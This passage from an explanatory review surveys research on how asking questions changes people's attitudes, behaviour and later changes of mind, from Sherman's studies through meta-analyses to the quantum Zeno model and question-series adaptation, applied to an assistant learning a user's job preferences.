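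The German pandemic experiment described earlier also found few effects, but one of its less certain results suggests that a change can last. People who had taken the weekly surveys differed from the others in how they weighed the economic damage of pandemic restrictions against their benefits. The difference was about the same size in all three later surveys that included this question, the last of them a year after the weekly surveys ended. The difference was not statistically significant after the strict correction for the number of tests, so it may be due to chance.

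The laboratory and panel results may conflict less than they seem to. The students answered the same question up to six times in quick succession, and the researchers looked for an effect immediately. Pennay and colleagues looked for one after a year. Both results make sense if the effect fades. An assistant that asks Anna about her evenings several times in one conversation is closer to the laboratory study, while one that checks in once a year is closer to the Australian panel. Any limit on repeated questions should therefore depend on the time between them as well as their number.

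Researchers who compare only average answers can also easily miss growing extremity, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If repeated questions push half of a panel from 3 out of 10 down to 2 and the other half from 7 up to 8, the average is still 5. *Panel conditioning and scale reliability*, an earlier analysis of the British panel, describes a general view among researchers that repeated interviews have a negligible effect on the overall distribution of answers, but to detect growing extremity they would have to compare the spread of answers as well as the average.

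People who start with weak attitudes probably have the most room to change. Repeating a view does little to strengthen it for someone who has argued about capital punishment for twenty years, but someone who has never compared salary with evenings at home may form a view while answering. A panel survey about familiar political issues may therefore underestimate how much an assistant affects people's attitudes when it asks about unfamiliar trade-offs.

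### Why more consistent answers can mislead a learner

A system that learns preferences from answers will usually take greater consistency as a sign that it is learning well. Suppose that repetition triples both of Anna's weights, which raises her chance of choosing the better-paid job from 62% to 82%, as in the earlier example. Two of her answers to the same question now agree 70% of the time instead of 53%, and the assistant can predict her next answer better. The assistant seems to have learned more about her by both of these common tests, but the results improved because its questions made her easier to predict.

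This could lead it to act on her behalf too soon. If the assistant is allowed to decline a job offer once it is 80% sure she would, it may reach 80% only because it kept asking. The mistake is worse if repetition strengthens one weight more than the other, because the assistant would then be confident about a ranking she didn't have when the conversation began.

Greater consistency can also come from memory. Pennay and colleagues discuss freezing, survey researchers' term for repeating an old answer without checking whether it is still true. On average, their respondents gave the same answer in all four years to 10.7 of the 28 questions. Some of those opinions were probably stable, but we can't tell which from the answers alone. Freezing leads to the opposite error from the one in Anna's example, because the assistant would miss a change in her attitude if her answers stayed the same.

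Asking the question in another form can help here. If Anna has been choosing between pairs of jobs, the assistant could ask her what salary would make up for two lost evenings a week. She can't answer that by repeating her last choice, so if her answer agreed with her earlier choices, memory would be a less likely explanation. The agreement would not show that she had held the view all along, because the questions could have strengthened an attitude that then affected both kinds of answer.

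To look for that, the assistant could use a model fitted to her later answers to predict her earlier ones. If her weights had tripled, the model would predict that she chose the better-paid job at the start 20 percentage points more often than she did. But detecting that gap would take many early answers. With ten answers to equally close choices, her observed rate would typically differ from her true rate by about 15 percentage points through chance alone, so a gap of 20 points would not stand out. Forty answers would reduce the typical error to about 8 points, but if her attitude started to strengthen within the first few questions, most of those answers would come after the strengthening had begun.

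## How a question about an intention changes behaviour

Asking people whether they will do something can make them slightly more likely to do it. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect, or the mere-measurement effect. It complicates the usual test of external validity, which checks how well preferences measured by questions predict choices made elsewhere. The assistant could run this test by comparing Anna's answers with what she does. If she says she would take a job with free evenings and later accepts one, her answer seems to have been right, but she may have accepted the job partly because she had told the assistant she would.

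### Predictions that came true because someone asked

In a 1980 experiment by S. J. Sherman, callers asked 46 people picked at random from a city's telephone directory whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 22 said they would. Three days later, 45 of the 46 were asked to actually do it, and 14 (31%) agreed. Another 46 people got the request without the earlier question, and about 4% agreed.

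Comparison with the people who were not asked suggests that asking made the first group's predictions more accurate. Of the 22 people who said yes, 13 went on to agree, compared with one of the 23 who said no, so 35 of the 45 predictions (78%) were right. If these people had agreed at the same 4% rate as those who were not asked, only two would have agreed, and at most 25 predictions (56%) could have been right. Yamaguchi (2007), in *反応性の問題と予測妥当性の自己発生* (roughly, "Reactivity and the self-generation of predictive validity"), makes this argument with correlations. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was about 0.59, but it could not have exceeded 0.22 if asking had made no difference. The 4% rate is based on only two people who agreed, but even if the true rate were 15%, only about 30 of the 45 predictions could have been right.

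A question can also make people less likely to act. Sherman asked women students whether they would write an essay in favour of banning men from visiting their dormitories, whatever their own view of the ban. Only 29% expected to agree. When the request came two weeks later, 33% of the women who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 67% of those who had only heard that such a request might come. In both experiments, the question moved people towards the behaviour they preferred to say they would choose.

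Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987), in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, tried the technique on 60 students the evening before the 1984 US presidential election. They asked 32 of the students, chosen at random, whether they expected to vote, and all 32 said yes. Between 81% and 88% of this group voted, compared with 57–64% of the others, depending on how the researchers counted four students who claimed to have voted elsewhere. Callers also asked the 32 for their main reason, which may explain part of the difference. A similar experiment on registering to vote found a difference of about ten points that could easily have been due to chance.

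*Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior* (Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein, 1993) tested the effect on large purchases. According to the summary in *When Questions Change Behavior* (Levav and Fitzsimons, 2006), simply asking people whether they intended to buy a car raised purchases over the next six months by more than 35% in a nationally representative sample of more than 40,000 people. This is a relative increase, so if three people in a hundred would have bought a car anyway, the question would add about one buyer. *The effect of measuring intent on brand-level purchase behavior* (Fitzsimons and Morwitz, 1996) found that the question also made car owners more likely to buy the brand they already had. Similarly, asking Anna whether she plans to change jobs might draw her towards the kind of employer she already knows.

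A question that leaves average behaviour unchanged may still bring each person's behaviour closer to their answer, by encouraging those who said yes and discouraging those who said no. Researchers looked for this effect among customers of a French online grocer and among American buyers of cars and computers. According to a summary by MarketingProfs, the correlation between intentions and purchases was 58% greater among people who had taken a survey than among similar people who had not. The researchers had to predict the second group's intentions because nobody had asked about them, which makes the comparison less direct. But this is the most serious error for the assistant, because the test would make its understanding of Anna look better than it is.

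### How large the effect is

Four reviews have combined the results of these experiments. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) covered published studies of many kinds of behaviour. *A meta‐analytic synthesis of the question–behavior effect* (Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues, 2016) also included unpublished ones. A 2015 review led by Angela Rodrigues covered only randomised trials of health-related behaviour, such as exercise and cancer screening. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) updated that review with ten newer trials.

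| Review | Studies combined | Average effect (95% interval) | Extra people per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | 116 tests, many behaviours | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.30) | 11 |
| Spangenberg and colleagues | 104 studies, many behaviours | 0.28 (0.23 to 0.32) | 12 |
| Rodrigues's 2015 review | 33 health trials | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.13) | 4 |
| Miles and colleagues | 43 health trials | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.09) | 3 |

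The effects are in standard deviations. (Spangenberg and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.137, which converts to about 0.28.) For something that people either do or don't do, a standard formula turns an effect *d* into a change in the odds, meaning the number of people who do it divided by the number who don't:

odds after the question = odds without the question × e^(1.81*d*)

The last column assumes that 50 people in 100 would have acted anyway, which is odds of 1. An effect of 0.24 raises the odds to 1.55, or about 61 people in 100. If only 10 in 100 would have acted anyway, an effect of 0.24 adds about five people and an effect of 0.06 adds one.

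The larger estimates come partly from studies of students, who showed an average effect of 0.31 in Wood and colleagues' review, compared with 0.12 for other people. The average effect was 0.38 in laboratories and 0.17 elsewhere. This difference may be due to timing rather than setting, since 91% of the laboratory studies measured behaviour immediately after the question, compared with only 4% of the field studies. An assistant that asks Anna whether she would apply for a job and then opens the application form is closer to the laboratory studies in this respect.

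Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary also titled *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, argue that weak methods may have inflated Wood and colleagues' estimate. Wood and colleagues' review included studies that did not randomly assign people to groups, and it did not formally assess each study's risk of bias. It also classified behaviours differently from Rodrigues and colleagues' own review. When Rodrigues and colleagues sorted their own trials by Wood and colleagues' categories, their estimate for health behaviour rose from 0.09 to 0.14. That is about half of Wood and colleagues' 0.29, so classification explains only part of the gap.

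Both sides accept that publication bias has exaggerated the effect. Researchers often test it as a side project within a larger study, and may not report it if they find no effect. Wood and colleagues estimated that 18 such results were missing, and that including them would reduce the average effect from 0.24 to 0.15. They considered this a modest bias, and still thought the effect could be useful in public health. Rodrigues and colleagues were not persuaded, because the only preregistered trial in their 2015 review, meaning the only one whose plan was public before the results were known, found no effect. Two large trials published soon afterwards, on bowel cancer screening and organ donation, also found no effect.

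The update strengthens their case but does not settle it. Across six preregistered trials, Miles and colleagues found an average effect of −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04), compared with 0.09 in the other 37. But two-thirds of the people in the preregistered trials came from the screening trial, and the six results varied widely. The effect was also still 0.07 (0.04 to 0.11) in the trials with the lowest risk of bias, where it should have shrunk if poor methods explained all of it.

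A question could affect the people who answer it even if the average effect in these trials were near zero. In the screening trial, everyone got a letter and half also got a questionnaire. People who threw the questionnaire away still counted as having received it, whereas an assistant usually gets a reply. However, Wood and colleagues found no significant link between the share of people who returned a questionnaire and the size of its effect. Rodrigues and colleagues note that a questionnaire may work only as a reminder, so researchers should compare it with a plain reminder. This distinction matters less for the assistant, because a reminder that changed what Anna did would also spoil the test.

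There is little newer evidence. Long, Huberts and colleagues (2025), in *The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes*, searched for studies of patients published up to August 2024. They found that questions made the outcomes they studied 17% more likely (4% to 30%), which would raise a rate of 50 people in 100 to about 58. But the newest of their nine articles dates from 2018, and one combined its questionnaire with an intervention to motivate people. The review is therefore weak evidence against the findings of the preregistered trials.

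### Why a question might change what people do

A question may bring an existing attitude to mind, as in the experiments on repeated answers, and the attitude may then guide behaviour. Spangenberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which a general question about buying candy bars made people more likely to choose the ones they liked and less likely to choose the ones they disliked. This would be fairly harmless for a learner, since the behaviour would still reflect a real attitude, though more strongly than usual. But easier recall should fade, so it may not explain the effects that some studies have found up to a year later. Wood and colleagues found slightly larger effects in studies where more people answered and their attitudes were probably more favourable, but this explained almost none of the variation between studies.

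The explanation based on consistency is more worrying. Suppose the assistant asks Anna whether she will choose the job with free evenings. She says yes because she thinks a good parent would, remembers how often she has worked late, and takes the job to escape the discomfort of the mismatch. Her behaviour would then confirm an answer that never reflected what she wanted. Sherman's charity experiment fits this account, as does Spangenberg and colleagues' finding that effects were larger where failing to act carried more psychological risk. But Wood and colleagues did not find larger effects where people would probably feel worse about contradicting themselves. The two reviews also disagree about shopping. Wood and colleagues found larger effects for shopping than for charitable and other prosocial behaviour, while Spangenberg and colleagues found smaller effects for shopping than for socially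 beneficial behaviour.

Wood and colleagues found that questions had an average effect of −0.05 on risky or undesirable behaviour, which was not significantly different from zero. In Wilding, Conner and colleagues' *Questioning behavioural intentions increases both healthy and unhealthy snacking in three studies*, questions increased both kinds of snacking among 302 people. If people simply tried to live up to their standards, questions about bad habits should have reduced them.

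Levav and Fitzsimons propose that a question about an act makes people imagine doing it, and that people think they are likely to do what they can easily imagine. In their experiment, business students who were asked how likely they were to floss in the next two weeks later reported flossing 6.3 times on average, compared with 4.1 times for students asked about reading. Asking about a classmate's flossing, which is harder to imagine, had almost no effect (4.2 times).

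Their second experiment shows how much the wording can matter. They asked 99 students about their eating plans and later offered them cookies or rice cakes. Of those asked about orange drinks, 92% chose the cookies, compared with 65% of those asked about eating fatty food, 68% of those asked about *not* eating it, and 38% of those asked about *avoiding* it. Each group had only about 25 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. Across the studies that Wood and colleagues reviewed, effects were smaller when the question was easier to picture, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

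A question may also create an intention that stays active until the person has carried it out. This motivational account would explain why some effects last for months. Spangenberg and colleagues compared the four accounts by checking their predictions about when the effect should be larger against 104 studies. Of the predictions based on consistency, 58% were correct, compared with 50% for motivation, 29% for ease of imagining (which they grouped with similar ideas as "fluency"), and 25% for attitudes.

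These scores are only a rough guide, as Spangenberg and colleagues acknowledge, because each explanation made between seven and twelve predictions and some were easier to satisfy than others. For example, the motivation explanation scored a point because the effect did not shrink significantly over time. But it did shrink somewhat, as the other three explanations predicted, and Wood and colleagues found a significant decline. More than one explanation is probably right, so the assistant can't assume that Anna's behaviour after a question still reflects what she wanted before it.

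### Whether more questions have a larger effect

Wood and colleagues found no sign that several questions work better than one, as they should if a question works by bringing an attitude to mind or making an act easier to imagine. Each extra question about an intention or prediction went with a change of −0.03 in the effect (−0.09 to 0.03). When all questions about the behaviour were counted, the change was −0.003 per question (−0.01 to 0.001). Even at the top of the second range, twenty more questions would add only 0.02 to the effect.

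This is weak evidence that the number of questions doesn't matter. Most of the studies asked only one question about intentions, so the number varied little. Those that asked more also tended to wait longer before measuring behaviour, which could have hidden an effect of the extra questions. Long and colleagues could not test the effect of repeated questioning, because 87% of their studies had questioned people only once.

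In one trial in Miles and colleagues' review, researchers interviewed 92 young women every week for a year about pregnancy and contraception, and another 94 only at the start and end. Miles and colleagues pooled this trial with three others on sexual behaviour and found no significant effect overall, but that average is weak evidence about the effect of weekly questions.

The existing studies therefore can't show whether a twentieth question adds to the effect of the first. Their participants also said what they would do, not which of two invented jobs they preferred, and comparing invented jobs may affect behaviour less. But if a single question can produce most of the effect, asking Anna ten questions instead of twenty would not make her later behaviour a fair test of her answers. The assistant would also need to test how well it predicts choices it has never asked her about.

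## How giving an interim judgement slows later changes of mind

An assistant often passes on new information between its questions. Suppose Anna leans towards the better-paid job. Over an afternoon, the assistant finds out that the manager there sends messages at ten at night, that two people have just left the team, and that staff sometimes work Saturdays. It could ask which job she prefers after telling her each fact, or it could wait until it has told her everything. Several experiments suggest that she is more likely to stay with the better-paid job if the assistant asks after each fact, even though she gets the same information either way.

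### Twelve pieces of evidence against Mr Smith

*Zeno's paradox in decision making* (Yearsley and Pothos, 2016) reports the most direct test. Participants read about Smith, who was charged with murdering his flatmate, Dixon, by an overdose of sleeping pills. The prosecution said Smith had slipped the pills into Dixon's drink, and the defence said Dixon had taken them deliberately. Participants then judged Smith guilty or innocent and briefly explained why. Nearly all of them said innocent, and the researchers analysed only those people.

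Participants then read 12 pieces of evidence, all from the prosecution and all fairly weak. For example, Dixon was engaged to be married, and Smith had once been convicted of assault. One group gave a verdict only after reading all 12 pieces. Five other groups also gave interim verdicts, after every six, four, three, two or one pieces, giving between 2 and 12 verdicts on the same evidence. Each time, people explained their answer and then saw a reminder of it on a screen.

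Yearsley and Pothos ran the experiment with 450 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and repeated it with 581 people from a similar site, CrowdFlower. They measured the share of people in each group who answered "innocent" every time. If interim verdicts had no influence, this share should stay level or fall as the number of verdicts grows, because each verdict is another chance to say "guilty," even by mistake.

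On Mechanical Turk, the share of people who said "innocent" every time generally rose with the number of verdicts, then dipped when there were very many. Because these people also said "innocent" at the end, the rise means that more people finished with their original opinion. On CrowdFlower, the share fell when people gave one interim verdict and rose only when they gave more. Asking Anna for one interim verdict might therefore not hold her to her first view, and might even make her quicker to abandon it.

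### A model borrowed from quantum physics

Yearsley and Pothos predicted the slowing from a model that uses the probability rules of quantum physics, though they do not suggest that the brain is a quantum system. In physics, measuring an unstable particle often enough can in theory stop it from decaying. Physicists call this the quantum Zeno effect, after the Greek philosopher Zeno's paradox of an arrow that never seems to move.

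The model treats an opinion as the direction of a pointer. At 0° the person is certain to answer "innocent," and at 90° they are certain to answer "guilty." Each piece of evidence against Smith turns the pointer a little further towards 90°. Between the two, the answer is left to chance, and giving it moves the pointer. If the person says "innocent," the pointer goes back to 0°, and the next piece of evidence turns it from there.

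If θ is the pointer's angle, the probability of each answer is:

P(innocent) = cos²θ

P(guilty) = sin²θ

Suppose all the evidence together would turn the pointer by 90°. Someone who gives a single verdict at the end is certain to say "guilty." Someone who also gives one halfway through has turned only 45° by then, so they have a 50% chance of saying "innocent" and returning to 0°. The remaining evidence turns the pointer another 45°, which again leaves a 50% chance. They therefore have a 25% chance of saying "innocent" both times. For *N* equally spaced verdicts, the general formula is:

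P(innocent every time) = [cos²(90°/*N*)]^*N*

This gives 0 for one verdict, 0.25 for two, 0.53 for four and 0.78 for ten. The probability approaches 1 as *N* grows, because doubling the number of verdicts halves the angle the pointer turns between them, and halving a small angle cuts the chance of a changed answer at each verdict to about a quarter. With enough verdicts, the person would almost certainly not change their mind, however much evidence they had read.

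People don't follow this model exactly, so Yearsley and Pothos adjusted it in three ways. They allowed for answers that don't match the person's opinion, at an estimated rate of 3% on Mechanical Turk and 1% on CrowdFlower. They gave stronger evidence, as rated by the participants, a larger turn. They also let each further piece of evidence count for less, with this decline restarting after every verdict. They attribute the fall on CrowdFlower to this restart, because a verdict halfway through returned people to "innocent" but also made them give the remaining evidence more weight.

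For comparison, they built a conventional model in which evidence changes opinions but verdicts do not. They estimated the settings of both models from people's first verdicts after reading some evidence, before any interim verdict could have affected them. Everything the models predicted about interim verdicts followed from those settings. Yearsley and Pothos (2016), in *Intermediate Judgments Inhibit Belief Updating*, give the estimates for Mechanical Turk. Putting them into the two formulas produces these predictions for the share of people who say "innocent" every time:

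| Verdicts after the evidence began | Quantum model | Conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 2 | 55% | 49% |
| 3 | 61% | 47% |
| 4 | 64% | 46% |
| 6 | 66% | 43% |
| 12 | 61% | 36% |

The evidence was much weaker than in the idealised example. All 12 pieces together would turn the pointer by only about 43°, so about half of the people who gave no interim verdicts would still say "innocent". The quantum prediction falls at 12 verdicts because the 3% chance of a stray answer at each verdict adds up.

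The results followed the quantum pattern far more closely. Yearsley and Pothos report that the results favoured the quantum model by a factor of about 340,000, but this is probably an overstatement, because they calculated it from how closely each model matched the groups' averages, which leaves out most of the uncertainty about those averages. The conventional prediction also falls so steeply only because every verdict in the model carries a separate 3% risk of a stray answer. If the same few careless people gave most of the stray answers, the prediction would stay closer to 51%. With about 70 people in a group, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 12 points, so the experiment could not easily distinguish a flat line from a rise to 66%. The experiment is good evidence against this particular conventional model, but weaker evidence of how much interim verdicts slow later changes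 of mind.

### Whether people simply stand by what they said

A simpler explanation is that people remember their last answer and don't want to contradict it. The experiment made this especially likely, because participants wrote down a reason for each verdict and then saw a reminder of it.

Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, show that giving a single answer can have this effect. They paid 54 people to estimate the number of peas in a bowl, with more money for better estimates. First, 28 of them wrote down an estimate, which the experimenter recorded, while the others just looked at the bowl. They then told everyone that an earlier group's average estimate was 2,615, and asked for a final estimate. The true number was 3,000, and 23 of the 28 first estimates were further from it than 2,615 was.

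About 28% of the people who had written down an estimate finished within 300 peas of the hint, compared with 54% of those who had not. The final estimates of those who had written one down were on average 512 peas further from the truth, which cost them money. The groups were small. But Falk and Zimmermann (2018), in *Information Processing and Commitment*, again found that writing down an initial estimate made final beliefs less accurate. They attribute this to an internal desire to be consistent.

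Yearsley and Pothos accept that a model based on memory could reproduce their results, but they argue that it would need an unusual feature. Suppose someone says Smith is innocent after reading six pieces of evidence. In the idealised quantum model, the next six pieces affect that person as if they had never read the first six. In a memory-based model, remembering the verdict would therefore have to cancel the effect of the earlier evidence, rather than just add one more point in Smith's favour. Yearsley and Pothos doubt that such a model would be much more than a restatement of their own.

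But people might behave this way for an ordinary reason. After someone has weighed six facts, decided that they don't prove much and written down why, they may see no need to weigh those facts again. When the seventh arrives, they ask whether it alone is enough to change their verdict, and it usually isn't, because each fact is weak. Someone who waits until the end has to judge all 12 facts together.

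The two explanations also differ on what should happen when time passes or people see their old answers. *Quantum Zeno effect in decision-making* (Perini, Gronchi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 3,241 people, who judged a hypothetical person three times as they received new clues. They made the judgements either one right after another or 30 minutes apart, and only some of them could see their earlier answers. In the quantum model, the pointer drifts away from the last answer over time, so a delay should make people less consistent. The delay had this effect only when people could not see their earlier answers.

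Memory explains this pattern easily, because people forget their answers in half an hour unless someone reminds them. The quantum model could explain it too, but only if we also assume that seeing an old answer resets the pointer just as giving a new one does. Perini and colleagues reported the result in a conference abstract without effect sizes, so it is uncertain how much the delay reduced consistency.

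In *A double-slit experiment with human subjects*, Duffy and Loch-Temzelides (2021) studied how people answer the same question twice without new information. They asked 1,620 people to rate how much they agreed with the statement "I like the color green" from 0 to 10. Half of them entered a rating and saw it displayed. The other half kept a number in mind and said only whether it was one of six values, such as 7 or 7.5. People whose number was one of the six then rated the statement again. These second ratings varied much less among people who had entered their first rating (standard deviation 1.49) than among those who had kept it in mind (2.32).

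The researchers think forgetting is unlikely to explain the result, because most people finished within seconds. But people may find it harder to depart from a number they have entered and seen on the screen than from one they only thought of. The two groups were also not fully comparable. Only 29% of the people who entered a rating had chosen one of the six values, while 57% of those who kept their rating to themselves said they had. Many in the second group had probably thought of a different number, which would make their later ratings more varied. In a follow-up with 603 new people, both groups had to say whether their number was on the list. The standard deviation was only about 1.3 times as large among those who had kept the number to themselves, so the original comparison probably exaggerated the effect.

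A desire for consistency may not be the whole explanation. Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2021), in *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, reanalysed two experiments in which people estimated either the average direction of moving dots (10 people) or the average of 16 numbers (20 people). Halfway through, a signal told them either to judge the evidence so far, for example by saying whether the numbers averaged more or less than 50, or just to press a button. When people had made a judgement, the first half of the evidence influenced their final estimate more, and the second half less, than when they had only pressed a button. The signal came after the first half, so people could not have been watching that half more closely in expectation of judging it.

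*Decisions reduce sensitivity to subsequent information*, the 2015 paper that first reported the number experiment, compares two ways this could happen. A judgement might push the final estimate towards the chosen option, as a desire for consistency would, or it might reduce the weight people give to all later evidence. The data fitted the second explanation better. But Talluri and colleagues also found that people gave more weight to later evidence when it agreed with their judgement, and that this bias was stronger in people whose overall sensitivity fell more. People may therefore pay less attention to evidence after a judgement and also favour evidence that supports it.

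None of these findings depends on the quantum mathematics. Falk and Zimmermann attribute theirs to a desire for consistency, and Talluri and colleagues attribute theirs to a change in how the brain processes evidence. In *Quantum Cognition*, Pothos and Busemeyer (2022) still consider quantum probability useful where earlier judgements change a person's state of mind. Even if quantum probability turned out to be the wrong description of how people think, an assistant would still have to allow for the effect of its questions.

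An interim judgement might slow later changes of mind even if people keep it to themselves. Rossi (2020), in *The dynamical quantum Zeno effect in quantum decision theory*, proposes a version of the murder experiment in which people consider what they would do, such as whether they would report Smith or spend time with him, but never reveal their answer. Rossi's version of the quantum model predicts that this would also slow changes of opinion, but nobody seems to have run the experiment. If unspoken judgements did have this effect, that would count against the idea that people are only trying to look consistent to others, though they might still want to be consistent in their own eyes.

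### Checking in while Anna is still learning

Frequent check-ins could hold Anna to an early view even if the assistant never argues for it. Each discovery about the better-paid job is a small reason to reconsider. If the assistant asks for her view after every discovery, she may decide each time that late messages, or the occasional Saturday, are not enough to change her mind. If it asks only at the end, she has to weigh the late messages, the Saturday work and the team that people are leaving all together. This differs from attitudes strengthening through repetition, because Anna can give later facts too little weight without her view becoming more extreme.

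As with repeated questions, the assistant could mistake consistent answers for a firm preference. After 12 discoveries and 12 identical answers, it would probably infer that long hours matter little to her and might then recommend other jobs with long hours.

Waiting until the end would avoid the interim judgements, but not any effect of an opinion Anna gave at the start. Every participant in the murder experiment gave a verdict before reading the evidence, so the experiment can't show what effect that first verdict had. The pea experiment suggests that it could matter. An assistant that asks Anna's opinion before and after giving her information, to find out whether it changed her mind, may therefore reduce the change it is trying to measure. The Solomon design described earlier could measure that reduction across many users.

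How the assistant checks in probably matters as well as how often. Yearsley and Pothos had people explain every verdict, see a reminder of it and continue straight away, conditions that seem likely to strengthen the effect. An assistant that asks "You said you preferred the better-paid job. Is that still true?" recreates some of those conditions. Asking a fresh question an hour later, without mentioning her last answer, might slow her change of mind less, but the main evidence for this is Perini and colleagues' finding, which concerns judgements about a stranger.

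The results also may not carry over from judging facts to deciding what one wants. The participants judged how many peas there were and whether Smith poisoned Dixon, whereas Anna is deciding how much her evenings are worth to her. She may cling to her first answer less than the participants did, because people can change what they want without admitting a mistake, or more, because no fact about the job can prove her wrong.

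## How people adapt to a long run of similar questions

Anna's later answers can mislead an assistant even if her attitudes never change. By the tenth pair of jobs, she knows where the salary appears on the screen, roughly how high it goes and which details she can skip. She may then answer quickly and consistently, but in a way she would never use to choose a real job. Adaptation is this shift towards a way of deciding that suits the series of questions but that people may not use elsewhere.

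Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues argue in *The More You Ask, the Less You Get* (2022) that every question has two effects. The answer makes the estimate of a person's preferences more precise, but answering also moves the person further towards a way of deciding that fits only this task, so the estimate may become a precise measure of the wrong thing. If the second effect outgrows the first, more questions will eventually make the estimate worse at predicting what the person does elsewhere. They report that this can happen after as few as seven questions, which seems to be the closest anyone has come to measuring a limit.

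In a 2007 experiment by Kable and Glimcher, each person chose 144 times between $20 now and a larger sum later. Because the $20 never changed, people could ignore it and work out only how many dollars they would earn per day of waiting. This shortcut gives sensible answers in the experiment, but in most real decisions about money, the immediate sum varies.

Adaptation can also mean adopting a simple rule, giving one feature more weight, or getting bored and answering at random. Li and colleagues don't commit to one of these, and different people may adapt to the same questions differently.

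### What people look at

The first of their four studies tested whether people change how they decide as they answer more questions. The 300 participants each made 32 choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, such as $22 tomorrow or $27 in 45 days. Four boxes hid the two amounts and two delays in each choice, and participants opened them with a mouse. On average, they opened boxes 8.9 times on the first question and 4.9 times on the last.

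People may simply have become familiar with the layout, so the researchers also looked at the order in which they opened the boxes. Someone who moves from an amount to its delay is probably weighing up one option as a whole. Someone who moves from one amount to the other is comparing the options on a single feature. The Payne index summarises these moves:

Payne index = (moves within an option − moves between options) / (moves within an option + moves between options)

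The measure of how people compare options runs from −1, when someone only compares features, to +1, when someone only examines whole options. It fell by roughly 0.1 over each set of 16 questions, so people increasingly compared amounts with amounts or delays with delays.

To test whether the format of the questions affected this, the researchers showed some people the delays in days and others in hours. Comparisons of amounts increased more when the delays were in days, and comparisons of delays increased more when they were in hours, perhaps because numbers like 1,080 hours stand out. But the margins of error overlapped, so this is only weak evidence that the format affected how people adapted.

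The evidence that adaptation changed people's choices is also mixed. People who increasingly compared amounts became more willing to wait for the larger sum (a correlation of 0.31), but average patience did not change significantly over the series. People who saw hours had about half the odds of choosing the later sum, but this gap was there from the start and did not grow, so the wording itself probably caused it. People showed no sign of starting to answer at random. The second 16 questions nearly repeated the first 16, and answers matched as often for the later pairs of similar questions as for the earlier ones.

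### Whether more answers predict less

The next two studies tested predictions. Both used DEEP Time, a series of 20 questions that uses active learning to estimate two numbers for each person, β and δ:

value today of a sum paid after a delay *t* = sum × β × δ^*t*

A person values a sum paid today in full. Any delay multiplies that value by β, and each unit of delay also multiplies it by δ. With a β of 0.9 and a δ of 0.99 per day, $100 in 30 days is worth about $67 today.

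Li and colleagues estimated both numbers from each person's first answer, then from the first two, and so on up to all 20. They checked how well each estimate predicted something else about the same person. One group of 1,308 people had answered 12 other questions about choosing between money sooner and money later, and had reported everyday behaviour that involves a trade-off over time, such as smoking, flossing and paying off credit cards. They obtained credit scores for 417 people in another group.

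In the fourth study, 70 people answered a fixed series of 20 questions while a device tracked their eyes. For each question, they chose between four Dell computers that differed in price, screen size and four other features. They looked at 77% of the available information on the first question and 61% on the last, and increasingly concentrated on a few features. Either before or after the series, they also chose one of six computers, and the researchers tried to predict this choice from their other answers. One randomly drawn participant received a computer they had chosen, so people had some reason to choose carefully.

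A curve that rises and then dips may have dipped by chance. To check for this, the researchers compared the accuracy of the predictions at each number of questions with the average for all smaller numbers and the average for all larger ones. They called a point a peak, after which extra questions reduce accuracy, if it was the highest and significantly better than both averages. They called it the start of a plateau, after which extra questions don't help, if it was significantly better than the average before it, but neither it nor any later point was significantly better than the average of what followed.

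| What the answers predicted | Estimate used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 other choices about money | δ | Peak at question 9 |
| 12 other choices about money | β | Peak at question 7 |
| Everyday behaviour | δ | Plateau from question 6 |
| Everyday behaviour | β | No significant change |
| Credit score | δ | Plateau from question 7 |
| Credit score | β | Plateau from question 10 |
| Choice of computer made after the series | Value of each feature | Peak at question 6 |
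| Choice of computer made before the series | Value of each feature | Peak at question 3 |

Accuracy for the computers was the probability the model gave to the computer each person actually chose. Guessing would score 17%. When people chose after the series, the score reached 69% with six answers and averaged about 53% with seven or more. When they chose before the series, the score reached 56% with three answers and averaged about 46% with four or more.

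### How strong the evidence for a peak is

All four significant peaks were in predictions of choices that the researchers set. Predictions of everyday behaviour and credit scores stopped improving but did not become significantly worse. *Repetitive Questions in Studies Yield Bad Data*, a university news release by Holly Ober, quotes Li as saying that six or eight questions can be enough to make predictions of real-world behaviour worse, but the results don't show this. A decline might have been hard to detect, since credit scores depend on much besides patience, but nobody has yet shown one. Even a plateau would be a reason for the assistant to stop, because more questions could strengthen Anna's attitude or change her behaviour without improving its predictions.

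The peaks for the choices about money are also less impressive when examined closely. Predictions based on δ got worse after the second question before they improved, so they were not significantly better after nine questions than after one. The peak at question 7 for β is more convincing, because predictions had clearly improved by then and about 60% of the improvement was gone by question 20. But picking the highest of 20 points and then testing it makes a peak easier to find, and the researchers report no correction for this.

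Li and colleagues also point out that DEEP Time, like other active learning methods, tends to move towards close choices, so the later answers may have been worse because the questions were harder. This can't easily explain the whole decline, since a learner that allows correctly for random error should still gain a little from a difficult question, which would flatten the curve rather than bend it downwards. But if the learner underestimates the error in difficult answers, it will give those answers too much weight and its estimates could get worse.

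The computer study avoids this problem by using a fixed series, but each group had only about 35 people, and each person made only one choice for the researchers to predict. Everyone also saw the same questions in the same order, so the sixth question may have been unusually informative, or the seventh and eighth unusually misleading. The curve also doesn't look like steadily growing adaptation. Among people who chose after the series, the detailed results imply that the score fell from 69% to about 45% by question 14, then recovered to about 57% by question 20.

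Eye tracking gives some support to the adaptation explanation. Predictions tended to be worse when people had concentrated on fewer features, and this accounted for part of the decline. However, the link between concentration and accuracy narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059).

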